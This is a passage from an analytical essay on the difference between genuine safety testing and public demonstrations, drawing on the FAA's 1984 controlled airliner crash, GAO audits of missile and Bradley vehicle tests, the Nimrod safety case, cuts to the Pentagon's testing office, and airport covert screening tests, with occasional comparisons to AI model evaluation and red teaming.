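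According to TIME's *A jet crashes on purpose*, everyone aboard would have died. The FAA's engineers' best estimate was that 23 to 25% of a full load of 113 people might have escaped. They credited the additive with making the fire outside the plane die down after nine seconds and leaving the paint largely intact, and they blamed the fire that gutted the cabin on fuel that had entered the cargo area. Hayduk (1986), in *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration*, a volume of NASA conference proceedings, described the crash as a setback for the fuel researchers, but added that most people considered it unrepresentative of the survivable crashes in which the fuel would help.

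The evidence for either death toll was thin. The FAA based its estimate on how quickly smoke blocked the view of the cameras in the cabin, because nobody had installed instruments to measure heat, smoke or toxic gas. The planners had relied on cameras alone for the experiment on fire-resistant seats because they trusted the fuel and thought a fire was very unlikely. As a result, they missed some of the most useful data they could have collected. Demonstrations can therefore make flaws harder to find even when they don't take time away from looking for them.

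The crash did expose flaws. It revealed conditions in which the additive couldn't prevent a serious fire, which a perfect landing might not have done. All three digital flight recorders lost data during an impact that people could have survived, and the FAA concluded that it needed to revise its rules on how often recorders take readings. The fire also provided an accidental test of the seats. Fire-resistant rows alternated with ordinary ones, and where enough was left to compare, the fire-resistant seats had held up better. But this result came too late to inform the FAA's rule requiring such seats, which the agency had issued five days before the crash.

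The FAA's summary of the fuel program, *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft*, still concluded that the goal was achievable and that there seemed to be no insurmountable technical problems. However, the National Research Council reports that the agency's substantive research on safer fuel ended with the crash. An earlier program had ended in 1972, also after an unexpected fire in a crash test. The later program might have ended even without the fireball, because the fuel required changes to aircraft and airports and the airlines were already wary of it.

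One crash was a poor basis for judging the fuel in any case. Even if an additive prevented four out of five fires, a single public test would still have a 20% chance of ending in a fire.

### What the audience can't see

Harry Collins used the two crashes to distinguish experiments, demonstrations and displays of virtuosity. In an experiment, the people running it don't know what will happen, and specialists may argue for years about whether they did it properly. In a demonstration, the organizers have already practiced out of sight. A display of virtuosity shows what skilled people can do under conditions they have arranged, but this may tell us little about ordinary use.

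The train crash was mostly a demonstration. The airliner crash was also meant to be one, and it took considerable skill, since nobody had flown a four-engine jet by remote control before. When it went wrong, specialists began arguing about it as they would about an experiment.

In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch explain that such arguments are hard to settle because judging whether a test was done properly often requires knowing the right result, which is what the test was meant to establish. They call this the experimenter's regress. The fire shows that the additive doesn't work only if the crash was a good test, but judging that can require already knowing whether the additive works.

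People watching from a distance don't see this difficulty. Collins and Pinch call this "distance lends enchantment", meaning that science looks simpler and more certain to people further from the work. Viewers saw an intact flask and concluded that flasks were safe, or saw a fireball and concluded that the fuel was useless. They couldn't tell from watching that a crumpling locomotive is softer than a rigid target, or that a blade had gone into an engine.

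This argument shouldn't make us trust insiders too much. The FAA had spent eight years working mainly on this additive, and people in that position have a reason to blame a bad result on the test. The television audience was also right that the plane burned after hitting the ground gently enough for people to survive.

### Is the test like the real thing?

Trevor Pinch, Collins's coauthor, argued that we can learn about real use from any test only if we judge that the two are alike in the ways that matter. They always differ somehow, so a critic can point to a difference and a defender can reply that it's unimportant. We make the same judgment when we test an armored vehicle by firing live ammunition at it, or put an AI model in a staged scenario to see whether it will misbehave.

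A test's representativeness is how closely its conditions match those of real use. The complaints about the flasks concerned representativeness, because a model differs from a real flask and a 30 mph drop differs from a 100 mph crash. Much of the £4 million was spent checking whether those differences mattered.

An unrepresentative test can still be useful if it is harsher than real life. No railway has a perfectly rigid target beside the track, but a flask that survives hitting one should survive hitting something softer. This reasoning works only if the test is harsher in every way that matters. For instance, a flask that survives a hard drop may not survive a long fire.

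The airliner crash had the opposite problem. Its planners wanted a typical survivable accident, but they put steel blades in the plane's path to make sure fuel would spill. Real runways don't have such blades, and when the plane came in crooked, the blades helped produce a fire that the planners considered untypical. The FAA then set out to learn what share of past survivable accidents had resembled the actual crash. That was the right question, because a safety measure that fails in 2% of survivable crashes is very different from one that fails in half of them.

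### When the performance changes the result

Bank stress tests are a less dramatic example. A regulator imagines a severe recession and works out whether each bank has enough capital (roughly, its owners' money) to absorb its losses. Coombs (2020), in *What do stress tests test?*, studies these exercises as both experiments and demonstrations. A regulator can learn which banks are weak and also publish the results to reassure depositors and investors.

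The reassurance can make the banks safer, because a bank may fail simply when enough people expect it to and withdraw their money. A convincing show therefore has a direct benefit in banking that it doesn't have in engineering, where public trust doesn't make a flask any stronger. But regulators also have more reason to avoid an alarming result.

Rigorous testing is easier when someone can afford to fix the flaws it finds. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* describes the first American regulatory stress tests, in early 2009, as rigorous and realistic. The government had money available for banks that fell short, so regulators could offer a remedy when they reported a weakness.

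A good result is harder to interpret. In *Are stress tests still worth the stress?*, Aikman (2026) criticizes a test that found British banks would withstand a severe downturn. An estimate based on share prices suggested that the same banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital. The gap shows that a clean result from an official test can leave informed outsiders unconvinced, but it doesn't prove that the test was too easy, because share prices can be wrong too.

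### Did the shows replace the serious work?

The flask program shows that a demonstration need not crowd out the search for flaws. The crash came at the end, after the engineers had tested the models and studied real accidents, and they used those results to choose the angle of the flask.

The wish to convince people may even be why the research was funded. Tso and colleagues describe the whole program as an effort to demonstrate the flask's safety publicly, and note that much of it went beyond what the regulations required. Without the public's doubts, the CEGB might have kept using quarter-scale models and never learned where their results were misleading. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the demonstration would then have helped the search for flaws.

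Staging the crash took a team of 20, and 18 months passed between the first talks with the rail operators and the event. The team had to protect spectators from debris, build recorders that could survive the impact, and schedule the crash for midsummer to give the high-speed cameras enough light. Some of this work served the engineering as well as the publicity. The published accounts don't separate the cost of the crash from the rest of the £4 million, and they come largely from the CEGB and its engineering contractor, Arup, both of which had reason to describe the program as a success.

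It is also unclear how well the show worked. Garside writes that it mostly silenced the critics, but a survey of public opinion before and after would be better evidence.

The American crash also supported other research. Once the FAA had decided to destroy an airliner, other researchers could add seats, dummies and recorders for much less than it would cost to crash a plane of their own. But the fireball may have helped end the fuel program. If so, a public failure cut short work that engineers still thought promising, which is a different kind of harm from the one in the multitask model.

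We can't tell from these histories how common such demonstrations are. Collins and Pinch chose cases in which people disputed the conclusions, and they warn that these are not statistically representative of science and technology. People also tend to remember a train crash and forget the drop tests that came before it. To estimate how often demonstrations displace other testing, we would need the same kind of records as we would to show drift, but for a whole industry. The flask program had one train crash and over a hundred other tests, but those counts don't measure money or working hours, and they come from a single utility that could afford both kinds of test.

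## Weapons tests examined by official investigators

Most of what we know about the flask and the airliner comes from the organizations that crashed them. For some weapons tests, there is also an account from the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and can review test records when members ask. GAO has examined tests of a missile interceptor, an armored vehicle and a heat sensor, each time amid suspicions that the tests made a weapon look better than it was.

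### The interceptor that hit

Until the 1980s, American missile defenses relied on nuclear warheads because interceptors couldn't steer accurately enough to hit an incoming missile directly. The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tested an interceptor without a nuclear warhead, which would find its target with a heat-detecting infrared sensor and destroy it by running into it. The Army tried this four times over the Pacific in 1983 and 1984. The first three attempts failed. The fourth was the first successful interception of its kind, according to *The first ‘hit-to-kill’ kinetic energy interceptor missile*, a short history by the Army missile defense command's historical office (SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office).

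In 1993 the New York Times reported that the success was faked. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four former Reagan administration officials described a program to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defenses. Scientists on the project said the team had rigged the fourth test so that Congress would keep paying. One said the hit "looked beautiful, so Congress didn’t ask questions".

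GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of this. The Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits to impress the Soviet Union. The plan covered the first two tests, did not affect either result, and ended before the third. But the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor found the target with its own sensor rather than by following a beacon, and the collision destroyed it without help from an explosive charge.

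However, the Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. Congress did not hear about the brighter target or the deception plan. GAO still concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented how the interceptor performed.

Engineers have a good reason to brighten the target. If the interceptor misses a dim one, it's hard to tell whether the sensor or the steering failed. But a member of Congress who hears about the hit will probably assume that the interceptor can also find a real Soviet warhead, which nobody would brighten. Congress was like the buyer who doesn't know how the seller designed the test. The Pentagon could have prevented this misunderstanding by adding a sentence to its account saying that the target had been brightened.

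The fourth flight impressed its audience, but the three failures before it suggest that the organizers didn't know what would happen. The experiment as a whole therefore doesn't fit Collins's description of a demonstration, which the organizers have already practiced out of sight.

### Aiming away from the ammunition

In the mid-1980s the Army fired antitank weapons at Bradleys, armored vehicles that carry infantry, to find out what a hit would do to the vehicle and the people inside. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the first phase of these tests gave an unrealistic picture, partly because the Army had set conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The Army's report also left out how many casualties to expect and how often a hit would destroy the vehicle. An official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from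 critical areas.

There may have been an innocent reason for some of this. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), the Army's ballistics laboratory chose shots to cover areas where the outcome was uncertain. A shot into the ammunition would have destroyed a scarce vehicle to confirm the expected result. But Congress can't learn from such a test how a Bradley will fare in battle, where the enemy won't avoid the ammunition.

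Even these tests revealed serious flaws. The monitoring official reported that most of the antitank weapons did considerable damage, that the stored ammunition would be a major hazard to the crew, and that the halon gas could also be dangerous. GAO concluded that the Bradley, as the Army then built it, was highly vulnerable.

### Loaded and empty targets

The 1987 evaluation covered a wider program, which the Pentagon began in 1984, of firing Soviet weapons at American aircraft and armored vehicles. Live-fire tests like these differ in whether the target is a complete vehicle or a component, and in whether it carries the fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid that could burn or explode in combat:

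| | Loaded | Inert |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-scale** | A complete Bradley with fuel and ammunition aboard | A real tank with new armor and nothing aboard that can burn |
| **Component** | A single fuel cell, or an aircraft engine that might catch fire | A piece of armor with a warhead fired at it |

Tests of components or inert targets are cheaper, and an inert target may survive for another shot. But these tests provide only indirect evidence about a loaded vehicle, in which a small hole can be fatal if it leads to the ammunition. GAO found that tests of complete, loaded targets had already produced several "surprises", results that nobody had predicted and that other methods might have missed.

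These tests, which were also the most dramatic, revealed flaws that the computer models had missed. They are a counterexample to the simple complaint that spectacular tests reveal few flaws and quiet ones reveal many.

In the late 1950s, American, British and Canadian researchers set off 68 explosive charges against tanks in Canada. For the next quarter of a century, engineers mostly relied on models built from the results, with only occasional live-fire tests of armored vehicles. Funding for aircraft also moved toward computer modeling after a series of live-fire tests in the early 1970s.

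This is the closest thing to drift in GAO's reports, but it was the opposite of what critics of AI testing fear. Funding moved from explosions to calculations that few outsiders would ever see. The calculations also had a weak basis. The main model for armored vehicles estimated damage from the size of the hole a warhead made on the inside of the armor. A later analysis found very little relationship between hole size and damage in the Canadian data after excluding the largest charges, which were eight inches across.

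Full-scale tests also had problems. Targets were expensive and scarce, each shot provided little information, and the results could come too late for a major redesign. GAO also thought that critics had somewhat exaggerated how badly the models predicted damage. Supporters and opponents of modeling had both cited the same data as evidence for their side, because nobody had agreed on what would count as a successful prediction.

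A live-fire test also answers a narrower question than a viewer might think. The chance that an enemy destroys a vehicle is:

P(destroyed) = P(engaged) × P(hit, if engaged) × P(destroyed, if hit)

In GAO's example, the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, which multiply to a 14% chance that the vehicle is destroyed. A live-fire test starts with a hit, so it addresses only the last probability. A vehicle that burns fiercely in the test might still do well in battle if it is fast and hard to spot.

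### Who decides where to aim

In April 1986 a dispute over how to choose the shots halted the second phase of the Bradley tests. The Army's engineers wanted to use their judgment, because they knew the vehicle's design and the gaps in their models and didn't want to waste targets on shots that would teach them nothing. The Pentagon official who then ran the live-fire program wanted to choose shots at random from records of hits in past wars. Random selection would prevent anyone from favoring the vehicle, even by accident, and could reveal unexpected kinds of damage.

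The engineers mainly wanted measurements to improve their models, while the official wanted to find flaws that nobody had predicted. GAO thought no statistical method could settle the argument until the Pentagon decided which aim mattered more.

Combat records are also biased, because they leave out vehicles and aircraft that nobody recovered. During the Second World War, American analysts recorded where bullets and shell fragments had hit the bombers that returned. The places without holes were the vulnerable ones, since planes hit there had crashed. GAO considered this bias manageable, because analysts could usually see why a hit in one of those places would be fatal.

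As a compromise, the Army offered to draw an ellipse around the center of the vehicle and let the test director pick points inside it. The Army expected 68% of hits to land there, which is the share of a bell curve within one standard deviation of the average. But that figure applies to shots that vary only horizontally. When they also vary vertically, the share inside the ellipse is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%. In combat data on one type of antitank grenade, it was only 29%.

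The mistake mattered because people were already disputing whether less vulnerable parts had been moved toward the center of the Bradley. Concentrating shots there would have made the vehicle look safer than it was. GAO found no evidence that the Army intended this.

The Army eventually adopted a method from a National Research Council board. Under this method, testers picked shots partly at random, threw out near duplicates, and counted a shot as a kill without firing it if it would obviously destroy the vehicle. Every shot had to pass through the crew compartment. This concentrated the tests on what kills soldiers, but it could miss dangers that began elsewhere in the vehicle. GAO suggested another compromise, in which experts would choose some shots and the rest would be picked at random.

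### What ten shots can show

Most of the live-fire tests used considerably fewer than ten shots for each condition. Suppose that five shots out of ten destroy the target. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.31

The true chance of destruction could therefore be from about 19% to 81%. Firing 100 shots would narrow the range to between 40% and 60%, but nobody was going to supply that many targets.

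The Army planned to compare the standard Bradley with a safer version by firing 12 matched pairs of shots. GAO calculated that the safer version would have to do better in at least ten pairs for the result to be statistically significant. If the two versions were equally good, the "safer" one would still do better in nine or more pairs about 7% of the time by chance. The comparison could therefore easily miss a real but modest improvement.

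In another test, engineers fired six shots at part of an A-6 attack plane with protective foam inside that part, and six at the same part without the foam. They concluded that the foam didn't help, and the results later helped persuade the Navy and the manufacturer not to use it. GAO pointed out that the engineers had fired too few shots to support their conclusion statistically, though it didn't claim that the conclusion was wrong.

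Injuries were even harder to measure. Most tests used plywood mannequins, which cost about $8 each and couldn't register pressure, heat or the flash of an explosion.

A few shots are much more useful for finding flaws than for measuring how common they are. If a flaw appears in one of every five hits, ten random shots have an 89% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it appears in one of every 50, the chance is 18%. A few dramatic tests can therefore be worth running to find flaws, even when they are too few to show how safe the vehicle is. A clean result from ten shots would be weak evidence of safety, even if it looked convincing on film.

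### Why nobody wanted to lend a tank

The live-fire program had no budget for targets, and the armed services had no duty to provide them. Program officials spent much of their time marketing the program and competing with other users for equipment, which often arrived in poor condition. Persuasion took time away from testing, but the program would have had no targets without it.

The services had reasons to hold back on realistic testing. GAO observed that the Pentagon rewards some people for getting a weapon through procurement, and that a realistic test could unexpectedly threaten the weapon's progress. In the multitask model, employers neglect the search for flaws because they can't measure it, whereas some of the people with a say over the Pentagon's tests stood to lose if those tests found flaws.

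Finding a flaw didn't guarantee a repair, either. For most equipment already in service, no rule required managers to use test results or to stop production if a test revealed a serious problem.

### A success, with details to follow

In June 1997 the missile defense program tested whether a sensor in space could collect the heat signals needed to tell a mock warhead from decoys. Boeing supplied the sensor, and TRW wrote the software to analyze the signals. The test did not include an interception. Officials described it as an early experiment to reduce the risk in later flights, not as proof that the sensor met its requirements.

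The contractors called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) traced how the less flattering details reached the program office in writing:

| Date | What the contractors disclosed |
|---|---|
| August 1997 | Some sensor components didn't work as intended, and the sensor often detected targets where there were none |
| December 1997 | The sensor had a low probability of detecting targets, and the software wasn't always confident about what it saw |
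| April 1998 | The software had picked out the warhead in an analysis that used only about a third of the signals |

Officials told GAO that the contractors had explained all of this in person in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversation. GAO concluded that the written reports, taken together, gave the program office enough information to understand the test. It criticized words like "success" because the contractors hadn't defined them, so readers could interpret them differently.

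Using a third of the signals isn't necessarily dishonest. It would be reasonable to discard signals garbled by a faulty sensor, but not signals the software got wrong. A team of scientists from federally funded research centers tested the software and got essentially the same results as TRW. But the team used data the contractors had already processed, so GAO didn't accept its work as independent confirmation.

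A former TRW engineer had accused the company of hiding the software's weaknesses. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused the program office of concealing the sensor's failure by using fewer decoys in later tests. GAO confirmed that the office had cut the number of decoys, to a single large balloon in the early interception tests. Officials told GAO they did this after an independent panel advised that hitting a target was hard enough without decoys.

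This is the same as the argument for the brighter target in 1984. It is a good argument for an early test, but it gets weaker if later tests never restore the difficult conditions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Phil Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, later described interception tests as scripted for success. He said that the system had never hit a target at night, and that the decoys in one test looked like "specks of sand" beside the bright warhead. A missile defense official replied that the agency tests against the kinds of threat it expects.

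### Four years of paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The government commissioned a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) explains that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Haddon-Cave (2009) reports in *The Nimrod Review* that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role. The work took four years, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec.

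The Nimrod's safety case missed the fire risk that led to the loss of the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved came to treat the safety case as form-filling. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.

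The investigators reached that conclusion with the benefit of hindsight, since they already knew there had been a fire. But Risktec notes that earlier incidents should have served as warnings, so it was probably possible to find the hazard beforehand.

The safety case was a poor way to find flaws, even though engineers wrote it without a television audience. It fits Michael Power's account of auditing, in which people produce documents that an inspector can check. It also resembled a demonstration, because the engineers already believed the conclusion. The four years would have been better spent looking for leaks near hot pipes. A test done in private can fail because its testers already believe the conclusion, as easily as a public one can.

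### Which tests reach an investigator

GAO examined the 1984 interception after a newspaper story, and the 1997 sensor test after accusations from an engineer and a professor. Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because 14 people had died. We can't use cases like these to estimate how often testers mislead anyone, because investigators rarely look at tests that nobody complains about.

The bias affects both kinds of testing. These examples leave out public tests that ran honestly and led to a quiet repair, as well as careless safety cases for aircraft that happened not to catch fire. GAO's findings on the two missile tests were also milder than the accusations, and someone who had read only the newspaper story would have believed the 1984 hit was faked.

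Official investigations also have limits. GAO removed classified material from the public version of its 1987 evaluation, and it waited almost four months for key documents when reviewing the 1997 test.

### Testers who don't buy the weapons

In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee the Pentagon's operational testing, done under the conditions a weapon will meet in use. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces the office's creation to scandals such as rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Developers had already been testing whether weapons met their specifications. Operational testing checks whether they will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that campaigns on government oversight.

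The U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces* makes the director independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons. The military services still run many of the tests, but they must promptly report all their results to the director. This arrangement is weaker than the reform in Gujarat, where the plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes Dan Grazier, a critic of Pentagon procurement, as saying that the military testers "ultimately answer to the service".

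Congress then passed the live-fire law as part of the defense act for fiscal year 1987. According to GAO, a new combat vehicle or aircraft covered by the law can't go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired realistic weapons at it. The target must carry everything dangerous it would carry in combat. Testing must also happen early enough for engineers to fix any problems it reveals. The Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement by certifying to Congress that a test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

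The law required the most dramatic kind of test and tied it to repairs. It also dealt with the shortage of targets, at least for new weapons, by making each weapon's program pay for the testing.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, leaving it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that the cuts were expected to save $300 million a year.

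The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Senator Warren's office, citing another part of GAO's work, gives the starting figure as 126. The number of weapons programs the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop.

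The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The order also ended the office's contractor support, which cut off access to test data for about two months. Staff warned that weapons could reach soldiers with undocumented flaws. They had an interest in giving that warning, and GAO didn't count any flaws that the office had missed. The office's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that it continued to ensure adequate testing.

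In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon also took the office's annual reports off its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) includes an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, and notes that Congress has used them in deciding what to fund. The reports let people who would never visit a test range understand the results of operational testing, which gave the Pentagon a reason to fix flaws as well as find them.

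The cuts show that an organization can, within a few weeks, lose much of its capacity to find flaws. None of these accounts reports that the money or staff moved to demonstration work, so the cuts are not evidence of drift toward demonstrations. The Pentagon's stated aims were to save money and deliver weapons faster.

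## Airport screening, security theater and public hacks

Airport screening, unlike a Pentagon weapons test, happens in full view of the people it protects, so the government has a reason to care how it looks. The computer security specialist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong*, a 2007 profile of him. The term means measures that make people feel safer while doing little to make them safer, and critics of AI red teaming have since borrowed it. An undercover tester can check directly whether airport screening deserves the label by carrying a fake bomb to the checkpoint and seeing whether anyone finds it.

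### Feeling and reality

Schneier (2009) argues in *Beyond Security Theater* that security is both a feeling and a reality. After an attack, frightened people want their leaders to do something, and leaders gain from doing something visible whether or not it works. The National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, had no bullets in their guns. Leaders also often choose measures that fit the last attack. American airports banned box cutters, then screened shoes, then confiscated liquids, and each rule helps only if the next attackers repeat an old plan.

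Schneier thinks the best defenses are intelligence, investigation and emergency response. In 2006 British police arrested a group who planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Schneier points out that the police used old-fashioned methods, which would have caught the group whatever its target or explosive. But he says such measures "don't make good television" and don't help at election time. He adds that security theater uses up resources that could do more good elsewhere, so his argument covers reward, competition and yield.

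In *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, Schneier explains why voters often don't notice when a security measure doesn't work. If someone sells a useless burglar alarm, people will soon find out from the crime figures. But if there were no terrorist attacks before a new antiterrorism system and none after it, nobody can tell whether the system did anything. A team that searches for rare flaws has the same difficulty proving its worth.

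His evidence that the invisible measures prevent more harm is mostly examples, and there are examples on the other side. Roth (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, testified to Congress in *TSA* that the intelligence agencies had never heard of 17 of the 19 hijackers of 2001. French police questioned a man with explosives in his shoes and then let him board a flight to Miami. Roth agrees that intelligence stopped the liquid bombers, but concludes that there is no easy substitute for the checkpoint.

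Kevin Drum, replying to Schneier in Mother Jones, argued that the public will always demand a response to terrorism and politicians will always provide one, so security experts have to make effective measures compelling enough to compete with security theater. If he is right, people who look for flaws also have to make their own work compelling to the public.

### When theater is useful

Schneier had already softened his position in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), which he wrote after visiting a friend's newborn in the hospital. Each baby wore an electronic bracelet that would set off an alarm if someone carried the baby out of the ward. Over 22 years, strangers had abducted about one in 375,000 American babies, so the bracelets could prevent very little harm. But they were cheap, and Schneier concluded that they were mainly meant to calm mothers, who were more afraid than they needed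 to be.

He said the same of tamper-resistant seals on medicine, which drug companies introduced after highly publicized poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal, but the seals brought people's fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. He even decided the soldiers with empty guns had probably been a good idea.

Theater helps in these cases because people fear a danger more than they should. If they fear it too little, reassurance makes their judgment worse. The British electricity board's train crash was a fairly justified use of theater, since the engineers had good evidence that the flasks were safer than the public believed.

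The condition can also stop holding. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks objected that if the threat grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. Schneier still thought theater was usually not worth it. In 2007, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, adopted the phrase "security theater" to explain why he was lifting a ban on cigarette lighters. In response, Schneier called the agency's measures "bad theater" because they didn't even reassure anyone. By 2009 he was writing that leaders should calm people by acting calm.

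### The red team before 2001

After terrorists blew up Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the FAA, then responsible for airport security, created a red team of about four to eight people who traveled to airports and tried to get past security. The FAA's local offices also ran tests, but these were much easier. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers, describes local staff putting a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other belongings, as a terrorist might.

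The two kinds of test gave very different results. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) told the commission investigating the 2001 attacks that when a local office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the red team would find they caught about 10%. He had joined the team in 1995 and led many of its missions. A month after the attacks, he filed a complaint alleging that FAA managers had deliberately suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines.

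The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated these claims and confirmed about half of them, but found no deliberate suppression. The red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and the FAA had grossly mismanaged the team. Headquarters read the team's reports but didn't track whether anyone fixed the problems. It also sent letters of correction to airlines without routinely showing them to the local offices that were supposed to follow up.

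One dispute was about advance notice. In 1999 the team's manager told its members to contact local officials before testing bomb-detection machines, because they kept finding the machines out of service. Dzakovic said that airports then passed every test on his next two missions, and that the usual failures returned when he stopped giving notice. The investigators found that failures rose slightly overall after the change. Dzakovic replied that most of the team ignored the instruction and that the test objects became harder to spot. If he was right, the overall figures don't measure the effect of giving notice.

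The team's most striking result came from Frankfurt in 1996, where screeners missed all 31 fake bombs it sent through in checked baggage. Dzakovic described this as a warning that the FAA ignored. According to the investigators, however, managers had expected the screeners to fail and had ordered the tests to get figures that would persuade Congress to pay for better machines. On that account, Frankfurt was a demonstration meant to get a known flaw fixed. The machines were in use by 2003, although by then the 2001 attacks had given Congress a much stronger reason to buy them.

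In its other work, the red team searched for flaws through realistic, unpublicized tests, which the investigators concluded had generally failed to produce lasting improvement. The testers got little reward for this work. TSA, which took over airport security after the attacks, barred all of them from its new covert testing program. Dzakovic testified that he spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling binders. The Special Counsel objected to this treatment because the investigators had blamed the managers, not the testers. Dzakovic's claim of retaliation was still pending, and one aggrieved employee's experience can't show how agencies usually treat people who find flaws.

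### Leaked figures and official ones

TSA keeps most of its covert test results secret, so the best-known failure rates come from leaks. *Undercover agents slip bombs past DIA screeners* (Sherman, 2007), a Denver television station's report, cited unnamed sources who said testers got about 90% of simulated weapons past the city's airport checkpoints that February. One tester had a fake bomb taped to her leg. When the metal detector sounded, she told the screener that the object was a surgical bandage. TSA would not confirm the figures, and the sources did not give the number of tests.

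In October 2007, USA Today obtained a classified TSA report on tests at three airports. According to AviationPros' *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007), a reprint of the story, screeners missed about 75% of fake bombs in some 70 tests at Los Angeles, 60% in 75 tests at Chicago and 20% in 145 tests at San Francisco. SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (2007) reports that TSA confirmed the results.

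In 2015 ABC News, citing officials who knew the results, reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by Homeland Security testers. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), the public summary, withholds the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. Inspector General John Roth could tell Congress only that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports. ABC described trained red teams at dozens of airports, whereas Roth said that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. The leaked number may still be right, but ABC's sources or its reporters seem to have got some of the details wrong.

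| Tests | Unofficial figures | What officials said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| FAA red team, before 2001 | Breaches succeeded up to 90% of the time, according to Dzakovic | High failure rates throughout, including 31 out of 31 at Frankfurt |
| Denver, February 2007 | About 90% missed | No confirmation |
| Los Angeles, Chicago and San Francisco, 2005–2006 | 75%, 60% and 20% missed | Confirmed after the leak |
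| Inspector general, 2015 | 67 out of 70 missed | "Disappointing and troubling", with no figures |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the tests changed. TSA's chief told Congress in 2007 that testers had moved from whole bombs to small components, some the size of a pen cap. An agency can lower its failure rate by making the tests easier, as the FAA's local offices did, or raise it by making them harder. The TSA official who answered questions about Denver said he expected screeners to fail, because easy tests would teach them nothing.

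The differences among the three airports are more informative. With about 70 tests at Los Angeles and 145 at San Francisco, the margins of error are roughly 10 and 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 55-point gap between them. TSA reported that San Francisco's screeners faced constant covert tests and were more suspicious as a result. If so, the tests also worked as training. But San Francisco also used a private screening company, and the testers may not have hidden the same things in the same ways at each airport.

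### When the screeners know about the test

Covert tests can also become theater. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares tests run by TSA's local airport staff with the same tests run by teams from headquarters, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. It covers about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, local staff consistently reported higher detection rates than the headquarters teams did, and the difference was larger than TSA's standard allowed. For checked baggage, the difference was within the standard.

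The public never saw the local tests, but they still made security look better than it was. GAO's staff saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. A screener at another said that colleagues often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag. TSA was reporting the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

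Repairs were slow even when the testing was good. By September 2018, TSA's headquarters testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing them. The agency had closed one of them, after two years. The other eight had been open between four months and two and a half years, although officials said they used interim fixes while working on permanent ones.

### What a covert test leaves out

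A covert test estimates the chance that screeners miss a weapon when someone brings one. It doesn't measure how many people leave their weapons at home because they expect a search, how often screeners raise false alarms, or how calm passengers feel.

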